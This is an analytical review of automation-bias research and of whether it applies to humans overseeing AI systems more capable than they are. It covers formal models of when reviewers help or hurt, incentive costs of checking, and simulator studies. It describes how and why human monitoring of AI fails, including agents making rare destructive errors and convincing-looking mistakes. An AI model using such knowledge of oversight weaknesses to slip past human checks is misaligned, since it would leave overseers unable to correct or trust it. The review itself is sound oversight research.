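# Does what we know about automation bias apply to overseeing highly capable AI?

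## What automation bias is and what would have to carry over

Automation bias is people's tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves, so that the system's errors pass into their decisions. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues introduced the phrase in the 1990s while studying pilots in simulated flights, and researchers have since looked for the bias in hospitals, police forces and personnel departments. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to deliver high-risk systems in a way that lets human overseers remain aware of the bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act names no other psychological bias.

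Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from people using aids that were mediocre or made mistakes the person could have caught. AI systems now outperform many of the people whose job is to check them. Whether the old findings apply to overseeing these systems depends on what the experiments measured, so the terms need careful definition.

### The terms

A shopper who expects to pay about 30 euros but pays the 48 shown on the till without checking the receipt is showing automation bias. The bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following wrong advice from the system, as when a driver passes a "road closed" sign because the navigation route goes that way. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it.

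*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Someone who hasn't tested their smoke alarm in ten years is complacent, but someone who hasn't tested their doorbell probably isn't, since little follows if it fails. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it overlaps with automation bias, and that both occur in experts as well as novices.

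*Overreliance* means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. A tourist who orders tripe because a translation app rendered it as steak overrelies on the app. A driver who ignores a suggested detour and gets stuck in the traffic jam underrelies on the navigation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse, and they attributed disuse largely to false alarms.

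Both words describe what people do, whatever they feel about the machine. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, separate reliance from trust because people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, found that a computer aid for reading mammograms increased some readers' errors on some cases, and that this could happen even when readers said they mistrusted the tool. In one of the routes they describe, readers don't defer to the aid, but they spend time on its false prompts and so spend less time searching for what it did not mark. A missed problem is therefore weak evidence that the person believed the machine.

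### Reliability, the competence gap and checkability

Calling an AI system "better" can mean different things. *Reliability* is the share of cases the system gets right. The *competence gap* is the system's accuracy on a task minus the overseer's unaided accuracy on the same task, so it depends on who the overseer is.

Suppose an aid sorts photographs of skin marks into harmless and suspicious, and gets 75 of 100 right. A student working alone gets 60 right, so the competence gap is plus 15 points, and the student would score higher by adopting the aid's answer every time. A dermatologist working alone gets 90 right, so the gap is minus 15 points, and adopting every answer would raise the dermatologist's mistakes from 10 to 25. If an experimenter reports only that the aid was 75% reliable, readers can't tell whether agreeing with it was sensible, because that also depends on how accurate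 the participants were alone.

The gap is also an average over cases. The student may recognise a bruise or a tattoo that the aid classes as suspicious, and by overruling the aid only in such cases, can outperform both the aid and their own unaided judgement. Researchers call it *complementarity* when a person and a system together do better than either alone. This is possible even with a positive gap, provided the weaker party can tell which cases to overrule.

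*Checkability* is whether the overseer can check an output without redoing the task. Someone who could never find the factors of a 30-digit number can confirm a proposed pair by multiplying them. But a loan officer cannot check today whether a borrower will default in three years, even if the model predicting it is no better than the officer. The size of the capability gap between model and overseer therefore doesn't determine whether an output can be checked. Checkability also affects how people behave. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws on earlier experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance when verifying the AI's output was easy relative to solving the task alone. In other experiments, explanations increased overreliance.

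### Why the early experimenters could call it a bias

In the best-known early experiment, described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students each ran eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students that the gauges and map on the screen were always correct, which was true, and that the aid could make mistakes. Even so, on average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

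The students had the skill to respond correctly and only needed to look at a gauge, so "bias" was a fair word for what happened. By a rough count, the aid was already slightly more accurate than they were. It handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, while students without it averaged 83.68. Students could have caught the aid's errors because the task could be checked at a glance, and their own accuracy had little to do with it.

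Medical experimenters usually do something similar, planting wrong advice in cases where they know the true diagnosis and a trained reader can find it in the image. Researchers' scoring methods often also assume that the person could have found the right answer alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a measure from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which counts the cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. This measure can undercount the errors that a weak overseer accepts. If the system is wrong on 5 cases in 100, and the overseer alone would have got one of those five right, then accepting everything lets all five errors through, but the measure counts only one. An overseer who would have got none of the five right scores zero, which looks like perfect resistance to automation bias, even after accepting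 every answer the system gave.

When an AI outperforms its overseer, the overseer may have no reliable, independent way to check its work. Someone reviewing a long program that an AI wrote may have a few tests to run, but for the rest must rely on their own judgement, which is less accurate than the system's, or on an explanation from the same system. Researchers call the search for ways around this problem *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) follows Bowman and colleagues in defining it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people on most of the skills the task needs. In that situation, the fact that a person accepted a wrong answer no longer implies that they could have caught the error.

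### Two expectations about better systems

Many human factors researchers would expect automation bias to get worse with highly capable AI. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review which found that people often stop evaluating output critically once they perceive a system as highly reliable, and that undue trust becomes more likely as verification becomes more complex. A more capable AI plausibly worsens both problems, because it fails less often in front of its users and takes on work that is harder to check. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes automation bias as uncritical deference to a technology that people deem more proficient than themselves, and an AI that really is more proficient would seem especially likely to prompt it. Warnings may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training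 nor instructions prevent the bias. A high success rate can also hide the failure that matters, as when an AI agent makes 999 routine changes correctly and deletes a customer database on the thousandth.

The opposite expectation is that most of this deference will be correct and that calling it a bias is a mistake. If a system is right more often than its overseer, and the overseer cannot tell which cases are the exceptions, the overseer does best by following it. Skitka's data give this view some support. Students with the aid got 88.67 of 100 events right, about five more than students without it. They got roughly eleven more right where the aid was right and roughly six fewer where it was wrong. The abstract of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), states that unaided participants outperformed aided ones, which is true for the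 events the aid missed but not overall.

People also sometimes make the reverse error, called algorithm aversion, and reject an algorithm even after seeing evidence that it performs better than they do. Each such rejection does more harm on average as the competence gap widens. Some policy proposals already base deference to a system on its record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people cannot approve every action of an AI agent, and recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability.

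Complacency raises the same dispute, because its definition assumes there is a correct amount of checking. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that calling operators complacent blames them when the fault often lies in the tool. One way to settle such a case is to calculate the optimal way to monitor. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation and finds that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the optimum. That counts against the idea that people check as much as they should, at least where checking means glancing at an instrument.

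The two camps are partly answering different questions. Suppose a system is right in 98 cases out of 100 and an overseer working alone would be right in 80. An overseer who accepts every output gets 98 decisions right, so deference can be the right policy for that person. But it provides no oversight, because the *detection rate*, the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, is zero, and the organisation would get the same results without an overseer. The camps still disagree about whether the overseer could identify the two wrong outputs without rejecting too many correct ones (how many is too many depends on the numbers and the stakes), and about whether those two errors would be trivial or disastrous. Knowing how reliable the system is, or how much more competent it is than the overseer, doesn't settle either question.

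### What recent reviews conclude about present-day AI

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. Eleven of the studies came from healthcare. The most common measure was how often people agreed with a wrong AI recommendation. They conclude that professional experience protects people best against automation bias, though incompletely. Explanations often made a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Romeo and Conti favour getting people to put more effort into verification. But three of the studies found no general automation bias, and reported that people took the advice that matched what they already believed.

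The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size varies with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

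These conclusions seem sound for the situations the experimenters studied. They are much less informative about an overseer who is less capable than the system, because both of Romeo and Conti's main protections depend on the overseer's ability. Expertise helps a person who knows more than the system about the case in hand, and effort at verification helps when the person has something to check the answer against. Novices, the closest case in their review to a weaker overseer, did tend to follow wrong advice more. That finding may not extend to highly capable AI, because a novice with a flawed diagnostic aid can call a senior colleague, and there may be nobody to call when the system outperforms the senior colleague too. The review also excluded preprints and conference proceedings, where AI researchers publish much of their work on people using language models. The usual measure is less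 reliable with those models because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, an answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers argue a decline in people's decision-making skills could impair their ability to oversee AI systems in critical sectors, a possibility their 2026 report rates as highly speculative. The report's discussion of automation bias does not cover the case in which people's skills stay the same while AI systems become more capable. *Comprehension Audits* (October 2026) reports a related gap, with no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

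## What models predict as the system gets better

An overseer who accepts or rejects a system's answers corrects some mistakes and introduces others. As the system improves, the overseer has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to wrongly reject. This trade-off is part of the dispute about highly capable AI. Models of oversight start from it and then add reasons why people might check more or less.

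### The break-even rule

Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a bank transfer is fraudulent. The system gives an answer and the overseer accepts or rejects it. Rejecting a wrong answer produces a right one, and rejecting a right answer produces a wrong one. Call the system's reliability a and the overseer's detection rate H. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of the system's right outputs that the overseer rejects. The accuracy of the two together is then

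a(1 − F) + (1 − a)H

where a(1 − F) is the right outputs that the overseer leaves alone and (1 − a)H is the wrong outputs that the overseer rejects. This is higher than a, the accuracy of the system alone, only if

H/F > a/(1 − a).

Suppose an overseer rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, so that H/F is 6.

| Reliability of the system | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right outputs spoiled per 1,000 cases | Joint accuracy |
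| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 150 | 75 | 82.5% |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 87% |
| 99% | 6 | 99 | 89.7% |

The overseer is equally good in each row, but adds 7.5 points to the weakest system and takes more than nine from the best. The overseer starts to make results worse when the system's reliability passes about 86%. To improve on a system that is right 99% of the time, an overseer would need to be more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one.

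H and F can change, because an overseer can become more reluctant to reject outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. In the standard version of signal detection theory, each output looks suspicious to some degree, wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, and the overseer rejects any output whose suspiciousness exceeds a chosen threshold. If the overseer above keeps the same ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones but picks the threshold that maximises accuracy with a 99% reliable system, H falls to about 1.3% and F to about one in 12,000. Joint accuracy is then 99.005%. So an overseer with the same skill who aims only for accuracy should accept almost everything, and a very low rate of *overrides* (decisions that depart from the system's output)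 is not in itself evidence of bias.

Real overseers often don't adjust this way. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of yes/no judgements on matters such as skin cancer and deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they rejected the AI's answer 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. The 80% alone looks like strong resistance to automation bias, but the two rates give an H/F of only 1.2. The AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements, so people needed a ratio of about 1.6 to break even. On these averages, they would have scored higher by switching to the AI's answer every time.

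The rule also overestimates how much overseers help when there are more than two possible answers, because someone who correctly rejects an answer must still find the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who rejected a wrong suggestion on the AI's low-confidence questions gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. An overseer with H = 0.6, F = 0.1 and that correction rate would improve only systems that are less than about 63% reliable.

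### Unequal stakes and uneven reliability

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, and in many oversight jobs that is unreasonable. If a missed error costs M and a wrongly rejected output costs R, review does more good than harm when

H/F > (a/(1 − a)) × (R/M).

With a 99% reliable system and an H/F of 6, review becomes worthwhile again once a missed error costs more than 16.5 times as much as a false alarm. For example, an AI agent might run commands on a company's servers. Ten in every 1,000 commands are destructive and cost €5,000 each, while blocking a harmless command wastes €10 of somebody's time. For every 1,000 commands, the overseer blocks six destructive ones, saving €30,000, and 99 harmless ones, wasting €990. Review would be worth up to about €29 per command, even though the overseer makes far more mistakes than the agent.

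High stakes also change how an overseer should behave. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the same overseer, using the best threshold, catches about 78% of errors and rejects about 22% of correct outputs. Whether an overseer accepts too many outputs therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is as well as on the system's record, and experimenters who score only accuracy ignore how bad the mistakes are.

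Reliability can also vary from moment to moment. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that a record of recent incidents improved predictions of AI agents' later failures in two archives of agent activity, though they describe the analysis as exploratory. One mistake may lead to others, as when a coding agent misreads a failing test, edits the wrong file and then misdiagnoses the result. If an agent's reliability drops from 99% to 80% after a mistake, the ratio needed to break even drops from 99 to 4, and an overseer who had been doing net harm can become useful for a while.

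### Detection can worsen while harm falls

As a system becomes more reliable, its overseer can catch a smaller share of its errors even as fewer errors get through. Suppose a system's reliability rises from 75% to 99% and its overseer, now less watchful, detects 40% of its errors instead of 80%. Missed errors fall from 5% of cases (a fifth of 25%) to 0.6% (three fifths of 1%). Judged by the detection rate, automation bias would be much worse, but there would probably be far fewer injured patients or bad loans.

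The improvement can disappear if people use the better system more. In this example, total missed errors exceed their original level once the number of cases grows more than 8.3-fold. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple because of AI-assisted development while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Even with the same number of cases, errors in 0.6% of them do more damage than errors in 5% did if each remaining error is ten times as harmful.

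In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) use experimental data to project how a better AI would change the accuracy of people and AI working together. They measured how often people correctly classified a statement as true or false after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. In the August 2026 version, they assume that people would respond to a stronger model's estimates in the same way. With GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, people with the final say reach 74.1%, against 73.3% for the AI alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, people are projected to reach 83.0%, against 86.4% for the AI alone. People's decisions become much more accurate, but giving them the final say now lowers accuracy by 3.4 points instead of raising it by 0.8. If people decide only the 13.9% of statements on which they are expected to do better than Sol,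 accuracy is 86.7%, just 0.3 points higher than with the AI alone.

The assumption that people respond to a stronger model as they did to a weaker one could easily be wrong, since they might learn to defer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on whether that assumption holds. The paper splits the effect of AI assistance into the value of the information it adds and a penalty for using that information badly. For instance, a doctor who has read a blood test may treat an AI's diagnosis as separate evidence when it rests on the same test. In the paper's model, if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually outperforms any assisted person.

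### Dell'Acqua's model of effort

So far, we have treated H and F as fixed properties of the overseer. But people can choose how hard to look, and a better system gives them less reason to look hard. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* pairs a simple model of that choice with an experiment on recruiters.

A recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good enough to hire. Suppose half of them are. A machine gives each candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores follow the density ks^(k−1) and bad candidates' scores follow k(1 − s)^(k−1). The number k is the machine's precision. At k = 1 the scores of good and bad candidates follow the same distribution, so they are useless, and as k grows, good candidates cluster near 1 and bad ones near 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

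P = s^(k−1) / [s^(k−1) + (1 − s)^(k−1)].

The recruiter can act on the score alone, or can make an effort that costs C and always reveals the truth. If a right decision is worth 1, effort yields 1 − C, while following the score yields P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. So the recruiter checks only when P lies between C and 1 − C. In terms of the score, checking stops below a threshold s* and above 1 − s*, where

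(s*/(1 − s*))^(k−1) = C/(1 − C).

The remaining mistakes are good candidates who score below s* and bad candidates who score above 1 − s*. Together they make up a share s*^k of all cases. For example, if C = 0.2 and k = 2, then s* is 0.2, so the recruiter checks everyone who scores between 0.2 and 0.8, and 4% of decisions are wrong. Keeping C at 0.2 and varying the precision gives the following results.

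| Precision k | Machine alone | Joint accuracy | Share of cases checked | Share of machine's errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 65% | 98.6% | 90% | 96% |
| 2 | 75% | 96.0% | 60% | 84% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 95.7% | 39% | 76% |
| 5 | 97% | 98.8% | 6% | 61% |

As the machine improves, joint accuracy falls until the machine alone is about 80% accurate. Beyond that, the machine improves faster than the recruiter's effort declines, and joint accuracy rises again, although the detection rate keeps falling.

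Nobody in this model is biased. The recruiter gains from every improvement in the machine because it saves effort, and any loss falls on an employer who cares about accuracy and doesn't bear the effort of checking. Joint accuracy follows a U-shape, with its lowest point at machines of middling quality. The model is therefore no reason to expect joint accuracy to keep falling as AI becomes highly capable, though it is often used as a reason to worry about better AI.

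### When effort does not guarantee the right answer

Dell'Acqua's model assumes that recruiters can always find the truth if they try, so they never do worse than the machine. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this rules out cases where the AI is more accurate than the person, and that with imperfect effort the curve would be J-shaped. Those are the cases that matter for overseeing highly capable AI, so the assumption needs testing.

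Suppose effort yields the right answer with probability h = 0.8, whatever the score, and the person then goes with that answer. Effort is now worth h − C, or 0.6, so the person checks only when the score puts the machine's chance of being right below 60%. For the four machines above, joint accuracy becomes about 75%, 80%, 85% and 97.3%. The person still adds 0.4 points to the best machine's accuracy, because the scores identify the rare cases where its answer is little better than a guess. The person checks 1.6% of cases and catches about 18% of the machine's errors, compared with 61% when effort always gave the right answer.

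If the machine gives answers without any indication of confidence, even that small gain disappears. The person can't tell which cases to check and, unless paid more, won't check any once the machine's accuracy exceeds h − C. If an employer forced the person to redo every case and keep their own answer, accuracy would fall from the machine's 97% to the person's 80%. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives a rule that would prevent this. Workers who want to maximise accuracy, and whose confidence is well calibrated, keep their own answer only when their confidence in it exceeds the AI's accuracy.

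Dell'Acqua also proves that people who underestimate the machine make better joint decisions, because distrust makes them check more. That result depends entirely on the assumption that people who make the effort are always right. If they are right only 80% of the time (h = 0.8), someone who distrusts the best machine enough to redo all its work gets 80% right instead of 97.3%.

An overseer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the result when finding a mistake is easier than doing the task. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who checks an AI's output for errors and redoes the task only after finding one. If the AI is right 97% of the time, and a worker who gets the task right 80% of the time detects half of the AI's errors, joint accuracy is 98.2%. But Huang and colleagues assume that the worker never rejects a correct output.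 If the worker also redid 5% of the correct ones, the gain would shrink from 1.2 percentage points to about 0.2.

Their model also implies that workers can stop checking abruptly. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so in their worked example, the minimum ability that makes any checking worthwhile is seven times as high at a 5% error rate as at 35%. One worker can therefore check while another of nearly equal ability delegates blindly.

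### The costs and benefits of checking

Psychologists have tested a similar idea without varying the machine's accuracy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of doing the task or checking the AI's answer against what they gain by being right, and they defer when the effort isn't worth it. If so, harder tasks should increase overreliance, while easier checking and higher pay for correct answers should reduce it.

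Across five studies, 731 people looked for the true exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong. When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route made no difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted on the largest, where following the route saved the most work. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

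The effect of pay suggests that at least some automation bias is a response to incentives rather than a reflex, and so could change as incentives change. But we can learn little from the maze tasks about a large competence gap. People working alone in pilot studies were about 83.5% accurate, slightly better than the AI, and every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake. A capable system may give wrong answers whose explanations contain no mistake that people can see. The cost-benefit account would then predict more deference, because checking would take more effort and achieve less.

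Paying people to check carefully becomes expensive when errors are rare. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses workers who are paid for accurate final answers. Let p be the AI's error rate and q the chance that the worker corrects an error, where q depends on the worker's effort. Accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q), so effort changes the outcome only in the fraction p of cases where the AI is wrong. If a careful check costs a reviewer the equivalent of €1 and always catches an error, the bonus for each correct answer must be at least €10 when the AI errs once in ten cases and €1,000 when it errs once in a thousand. Yin and colleagues prove that with simple bonuses and risk-neutral workers, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, and that it grows without limit under any payment rule based only on accuracy. They assume that full effort catches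 every error and never spoils a right answer, so a less able overseer would need a larger bonus.

This result extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that a rational firm may respond by dropping human oversight and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

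### What the evidence has to decide

These models make different predictions because they are based on different explanations of why errors get through. At least seven mechanisms could contribute, and a better system may affect them differently.

- *Diverted attention*: the overseer is busy with something else and doesn't look, like a pilot who is talking to air traffic control while a gauge drifts. This depends mainly on workload, so it could persist at any competence gap.
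- *Rarity of errors*: the overseer looks but misses the error because there are so few. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. If that holds for AI output, detection should worsen as reliability rises, even among people who are trying hard.
- *Reduced effort*: the overseer decides that checking isn't worth the trouble, as in Dell'Acqua's model. This should grow with reliability and respond to pay and stakes. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's estimates put in 9–11% less effort than people who didn't, with little loss in the quality of their own judgement.
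- *Inability to check*: the overseer tries and cannot tell. This should grow with the competence gap except where outputs are easy to verify, and neither pay nor warnings would fix it.
- *Harmful overrides*: the overseer rejects outputs that were right, as in algorithm aversion. Unless people do this less often, the damage grows as the system improves.
- *Errors that look right*: the system's mistakes become more convincing, as when a legal brief cites a plausible court case that doesn't exist. Detection would then fall even if the overseer's skill and effort stayed the same. Whether this happens may depend more on how developers train a system than on how accurate it is.
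- *Loss of skill*: the overseer gets worse at the task through lack of practice, so the competence gap widens even if the system stops improving. A single afternoon in a laboratory can't reveal this.

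## Simulator experiments on watching reliable automation

In the early 1990s, human factors researchers began to measure how well people watch automation that usually works. They had volunteers use a simplified flight simulator while a computer ran part of it. They chose how often the computer failed, so they could test whether people supervise automation less well when it is more reliable.

### The gauge-watching task

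Most of these experiments used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA program that puts three tasks on one screen. The participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, and pumps fuel between tanks to keep two of the tanks at a set level. The third task is to watch four gauges, whose pointers hover near the middle until a simulated malfunction shifts one.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the best-known experiment. Twenty-four adults did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand while automation handled the gauges. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. Normally the automation detected a malfunction, turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the displaced pointer and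 press a key before the gauge reset itself.

For half of the participants, the automation's reliability never changed. The automation fixed either 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56.25%, though a later review gives 52%). For the other half, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers suspected that people would form an early opinion of unchanging automation and stop questioning that opinion.

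*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the full experiment. People caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not reliability varied.

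The failures were easy to see, and people missed them because they were looking at something else. The instructions partly encouraged this. In the 1992 version, the experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, though they also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it. Thorough supervision also took a lot of effort. A malfunction lasted ten seconds, so to be sure of catching every one, participants had to look at the gauges about 60 times per block. With the better automation, they would find only two failures in those 60 checks.

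For the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the researchers switched the automation off, so participants had to catch every malfunction themselves. People who had worked with constant automation improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the others, so their poor monitoring persisted for at least a while after the automation was off.

Real equipment fails much less often than twice in ten minutes, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. About half of the people doing several tasks missed the failure, and they missed it more often when it came late in the session.

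### Whether better automation gets less scrutiny

The 1993 experiment doesn't show that more reliable automation makes people worse monitors, though researchers often cite it as evidence that reliable automation makes them complacent. People detected failures poorly when reliability stayed constant, but the difference between the high and low constant levels was not statistically significant. This somewhat surprised Parasuraman and colleagues, but they had only six people at each constant level in the 1992 version and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

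Most later experiments did find an effect. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) reported that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the constant-versus-variable experiment with 24 new participants and tracked their eye movements. This time the group with constantly high reliability did worse than every other group, including the one with constantly low reliability, and left longer gaps between looks at the gauges.

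Better automation fails less often, and the rarity of failures alone could explain a drop in detection. To check this, Bagheri and Jamieson compared only the blocks in which everyone's automation was 87.5% reliable. People who had also experienced the poor automation caught more failures than people who had only experienced the 87.5% reliable automation. Recent experience of a system's failures seems to keep people looking for them, even when the current failure rate is low.

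*Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) tested four levels of alarm reliability on engineering students, with 13 in each group. The alarm only signalled that something was wrong, so students still had to find the faulty gauge and reset it. The last column below assumes that students acted on every alarm.

| Reliability of the alarm | Unannounced malfunctions per block of 16 | Share of these that students caught | Malfunctions missed overall, per 100 |
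| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68.75% | 5 | 75% | 7.9 |
| 75% | 4 | 71% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 2 | 58% | 5.3 |
| 93.75% | 1 | 51% | 3.0 |

The students' detection rate fell, but so did the number of malfunctions they missed, a combination that simple models of oversight allow for. However, the fall in detection was not statistically significant, and the group with the best alarm faced only 39 unannounced malfunctions in total, of which they caught 20. Students with the two best alarms estimated the alarms' reliability at about 80% and 87%, below the true values, but still spent relatively little time looking at the gauges.

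Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, came closest to the reliability of real equipment. Their two studies included a test with only one failure across three sessions. People monitored less well as reliability rose, as they gained experience with the system, and when the display took more thought to interpret. In Bailey (2004), *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored less well overall.

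Together, these studies make it likely that people catch a smaller share of failures as reliability rises, at least when they have other work to do. We can't tell from them how steeply that share falls at very high reliability. An AI system that errs once in ten thousand cases is far more reliable than any system researchers have tested with enough failures to estimate a detection rate, since a single participant would see hardly any failures.

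### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled experiments that compared imperfect diagnostic aids with no aid. The combined performance of person and aid rose roughly in a straight line with the aid's reliability. Aids began to help at about 70% reliability, and below that people did worse than with no aid. The relationship was stronger when people were busy, presumably because they followed the aid more.

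The results of Onnasch and colleagues fit this reasonably well. Students with the 68.75% alarm still caught more malfunctions than students with no alarm, but they had to look at the gauges just as much, and they lost their early advantage in joystick performance.

The 70% figure is an average over particular tasks and people. It would be a mistake to use it as a general standard for AI, because an aid's value also depends on how accurate its user is alone. The figure is also a lower limit on reliability, and nothing in Wickens and Dixon's analysis suggests an upper limit beyond which more reliable automation makes the joint performance of user and aid worse.

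This differs from Dell'Acqua's U-shaped curve, in which joint accuracy first falls as the machine improves. The difference probably comes from how hard it is to check the machine. Dell'Acqua's recruiters check nearly everything when the machine is poor and always find the truth, so a better machine helps little at first. Someone flying a simulator with one hand can't check everything, so a better machine helps from the start.

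A few researchers in this tradition also considered automation that is more accurate than its user. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings about nearby aircraft, describes how such a user performs better with the automation than alone, but would do better still by relying on it completely. The shortfall comes from deferring too little, the opposite of the problem most simulator researchers warn about.

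### Wrong advice in the cockpit

People who just watch gauges can make only omission errors, so to study commission errors, experimenters also had to give participants wrong instructions. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, student volunteers followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions they received. In the trade press, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the experiment as a warning about modern aircraft, writing of automation's "seductively comforting displays".

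Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots, rather than students, who flew aircraft with "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that the experimenters arranged. When a computer message falsely reported an engine fire, all of them shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments showed nothing wrong. Afterwards, pilots often remembered seeing confirming signs of fire that had never appeared on the screen.

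These pilots could have checked the fire warning with a glance before shutting down the engine. If they had had no way to check, shutting it down might have been right, because a real fire can destroy an aircraft and an airliner can fly on its remaining engine. The pilots' false memories are also a problem for anyone who audits oversight by asking overseers what they looked at, because overseers may sincerely report checks they never made.

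*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person doesn't reliably help. Using a simulated life-support system, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that some participants followed a wrong diagnosis even after calling up the readings that contradicted it. Eye-tracking therefore gives an upper limit on how much people checked, because they have to look at a gauge to check it but can look without learning anything.

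### More automation, worse recovery

Automation can improve by taking over more of the job, as well as by becoming more reliable. Researchers call the share of the job it does the degree of automation, which increases as it moves from gathering information to interpreting it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the action. If a web server fails, a tool with a low degree of automation might collect the error logs, while one with a high degree might pick a fix and install it.

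Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments on the degree of automation. More automation improved performance while it worked, and somewhat reduced workload. When the automation failed, people who had been using more of it coped worse and knew less about the state of the system. The harm was most likely once the automation chose actions as well as interpreting information.

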